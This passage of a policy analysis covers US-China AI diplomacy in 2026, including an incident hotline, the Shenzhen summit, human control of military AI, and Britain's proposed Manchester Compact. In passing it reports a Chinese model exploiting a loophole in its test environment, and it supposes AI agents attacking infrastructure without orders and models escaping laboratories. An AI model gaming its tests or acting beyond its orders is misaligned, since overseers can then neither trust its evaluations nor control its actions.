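The two accounts agree in substance. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would have to define the systems it covered.

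Neither account mentions training or suggests a legal penalty for failing to report an incident. They also don't specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, but that is an aim rather than a procedure. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

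Rival governments can agree on a way to communicate before they agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Nobody can show that the hotline caused the test ban, but fear after the missile crisis had made both governments willing to accept the two measures.

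A channel does not help, however, if one side refuses to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, expects something similar with AI. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarises her view that Beijing would respond to a major security incident by closing itself off and withholding what had happened, as it did with Covid-19. Washington also has reasons to stay silent, because a government that reported every model's escape from a laboratory would show its rival what its newest models could do, much as arms inspections can reveal more than violations.

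Realists can explain the channel without assuming trust. If AI agents belonging to an American company attacked a Chinese power station without orders, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and both governments would be safer if Washington could explain quickly. Bessent also suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Realists expected the first agreements to be about such third parties.

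Constructivists would treat the first serious incident as the main test of whether the two governments could build trust. If one government reported an embarrassing accident and the other did not exploit the admission, each would have some reason to believe the other's next report. Reports of near misses could also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

Amodei had suggested to the Security Council that week that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and only after that build a global alert system. The United States and China instead began with alerts, which require less of them than the other two steps.

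### Why China objects to a slowdown

Ten days before the summit, Beijing had rejected Amodei's call for pacing. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* reports that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. That premise was clear in Amodei's proposal, which combined pacing with measures to preserve the American lead.

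Chinese policy documents support the first half of her view. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg commentary, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the safety framework Beijing published in September warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control. In October the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines calling for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that the guidelines set a direction and leave agencies to work out what companies must do. They are hardly a plan to slow AI development, since they also promote wider use of AI and faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies.

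Some people in the Chinese industry think their AI has not yet reached a dangerous stage. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating. He said developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If his view is common, China has two reasons to keep going, because it is behind and it thinks the danger is further away. Thorbecke answers that Chinese systems have also begun to misbehave. An American security firm found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its test environment.

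China proposes giving the United Nations the central role, as an alternative to pacing. Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said that the UN should lead in building a fairer system of governance. China has also built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at a 2025 summit in South Korea and said that it could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. It began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of its founders, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg takes as a criticism of American chip controls.

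A realist would point out that this position suits China's interests well. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, many of them want cheap access to AI, and the United States has already been outvoted there. China also has a veto in the Security Council, which can pass binding resolutions. A constructivist would give more weight to status, since China objects above all to rules that treat its rise as a threat.

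A UN proposal to inspect the largest data centres in every country would be one way to tell these motives apart. China would find a reason to refuse if it mainly wanted votes against the United States. If equal treatment mattered more, it might accept inspectors who also visited American sites, though it could still refuse for fear of exposing military secrets.

Trump's claim that China shared his position was therefore partly right. Neither government has offered to limit its own AI training, but Xi has called for international rules on AI, while Trump has rejected them.

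### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Sharing test methods would not restrict how anyone trains models, but it could give the two governments a common way to measure how dangerous a model is, which they would need before they could agree on where to set a limit.

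Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump had told the other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. At the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain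 chip row*.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times had assumed the date referred to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have counted. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, energy and Iran. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session on AI. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two countries' new trade board first met on 13 November and that a working group on farming would soon follow.

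BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but no official text appears to use those words. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism. Until one of the governments publishes such guardrails, there is no good reason to count them as agreed.

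The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made a more definite agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways in the same interview. He first applied it to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement.

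The agreement's effect depends on which military decisions it covers. If it covers all of them, a ship's defences could not fire at an incoming missile on their own, but if it covers only the launch of major operations, a general could order an attack and leave drones to choose every target.

What Bessent described resembles the Biden–Xi statement, extended from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. Its status is weaker because it rests on an American official's description, while the Chinese accounts mention only Xi's general wish for human control. Nobody has explained how either country would check what the other's weapons do. Under such an arrangement, companies could still train models of any capability, and the armed forces could still use them to advise commanders.

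Bessent said that the promise had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. This strongly supports the realist view that rivals readily make promises that do not limit their competition. The constructivist can reply that the idea has outlasted a change of president and grown broader under an administration that dislikes international rules. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 governments endorsed at a conference in Spain. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, they later agreed with each other to some of what they had refused in the larger group.

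### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
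- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute stressed that it was unsure, but thought AI might outpace people's ability to supervise it if development continued as it was. It also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls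 for global action*.

The previous week a cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He told the committee that Britain had also suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Several of the last century's weapons limits followed shared scares. These attacks have alarmed the British government, but it is too early to tell whether the American and Chinese governments share that alarm.

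The guardrails are goals, and most concern what people know about AI rather than how much of it companies may build. The first could become a limit on training if governments read it strictly. A developer would then have to prove that people could control its next model before training it, which is roughly what OpenAI has proposed. The third would give outsiders a way to check on developers, which the US–China dialogue lacks. Burnham still asked for less than Amodei, who wants the law to let authorities block developers from training a model that lacks adequate safeguards. The British announcement promised a cyber security bill but no domestic law on frontier training.

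The compact would probably not bind anyone either, because G20 leaders issue declarations by consensus and do not normally write treaties. Britain hopes to have the text signed at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If Amodei was right in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away, the signing would come too late to prevent it. The institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year.

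A realist would observe that Britain owns none of the leading developers (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google controls it). Britain would therefore lose little from rules on frontier AI and would gain a say in a contest between stronger countries. A constructivist would reply that most countries are in the same position and have not proposed a compact. Britain proposed one after its own scientists told the prime minister they were worried.

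### A popular norm and an unpopular one

By the end of November, Xi, Burnham, Bessent and Pakistan's foreign minister had all said that humans should keep control of AI. The norm is spreading from its first campaigners to governments, as in the second stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, partly because each government can decide what it means. Bessent applied it to military operations, while Burnham used it to mean that people should be able to step in when a system goes wrong. VOA notes that China's idea of AI safety includes suppressing politically sensitive content, so a Chinese official may see censorship as part of keeping AI under control. None of these interpretations specifies which models companies must not train.

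A norm against training beyond a certain capability is still in its first stage. Scientists, campaigners and some company leaders support it, but neither the American nor the Chinese government does.

| Step | Does it bind? | Does it limit training? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | No | No | It contains little to check |
| **Biden–Xi statement, 2024** | No | No | No |
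| **UN panel and dialogue, 2025** | Not on developers | No | The panel can only assess evidence |
| **Call for red lines, 2025** | No, but it seeks enforceable rules | Some of its examples would | Only if governments accepted inspection |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026** | Apparently not | No | Only by learning of an incident some other way |
| **Humans in military decisions, November 2026** | No published text | No | No |
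| **Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026** | Probably not | Not as announced | Independent experts would check developers |

The 117 governments that voted for the UN panel supported studying AI, not restricting it. They make up about 61% of the UN's membership, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of one-third, but that share can give a misleading impression of progress towards binding rules. The United States, which has most of the leading laboratories, voted against the panel.

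### Can middle powers start a norm that Washington opposes?

At the APEC summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" for international frameworks. Canada and Britain are middle powers, countries with some influence but not enough to impose rules on the strongest. Middle powers have led campaigns before, including the one for the landmine treaty, but a limit on frontier training needs the participation of the United States and China. Outvoting those two governments would not be enough, so middle powers would have to change what they do.

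Britain does have expertise. ABC News reports that the AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the AISI's budget. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to use external auditors, who will need standards to audit against. If those auditors adopted the AISI's standards, American companies could end up following a British norm without any decision by Congress or the president. But Burnham has only asked the companies to cooperate, so a company that disliked a test's results could stop handing over its models.

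Middle powers also control things that AI companies need. The Netherlands could in theory block ASML from selling lithography machines to any chipmaker whose customers exceeded a limit on training, and the EU could close its market to those customers' models. Realists would take this seriously because it would be coercion more than persuasion. But they would add that ASML's machines contain American parts and that the Dutch rely on the United States for their defence, which gives Washington leverage to resist the threat.

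The other governments could also go ahead and leave the United States isolated. At the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017, the 19 other members reaffirmed their commitment to the Paris climate agreement and noted the American decision to leave it. Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, and Trump later withdrew the country again. A similar Manchester Compact would not restrain American laboratories, but a later administration could join it. Trump has two years left in office, though, and if AI systems soon begin to design their successors, the models the compact was meant to prevent may be built before the next president can join.

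Who proposes the rule may also matter. The United States would probably treat a limit sponsored by China's new organisation as an attempt to weaken it, whatever the text said. It might respond differently if the same text came from Britain, an ally whose laboratories it does not fear, and a constructivist would count this as the middle powers' main advantage. China might in turn suspect that a British text served American interests. Canada, Britain and others would have to convince both countries with a proposal that neither froze the American lead nor asked the United States to give it up without something in return.

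The nearest opportunity for rules in Washington may be in incident reporting. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027. According to VOA, it has no independent regulatory role, but it will probably review how companies report security breaches and other incidents. If it recommended reporting rules similar to the AISI's, Trump could adopt them as his own policy without accepting regulation from abroad.
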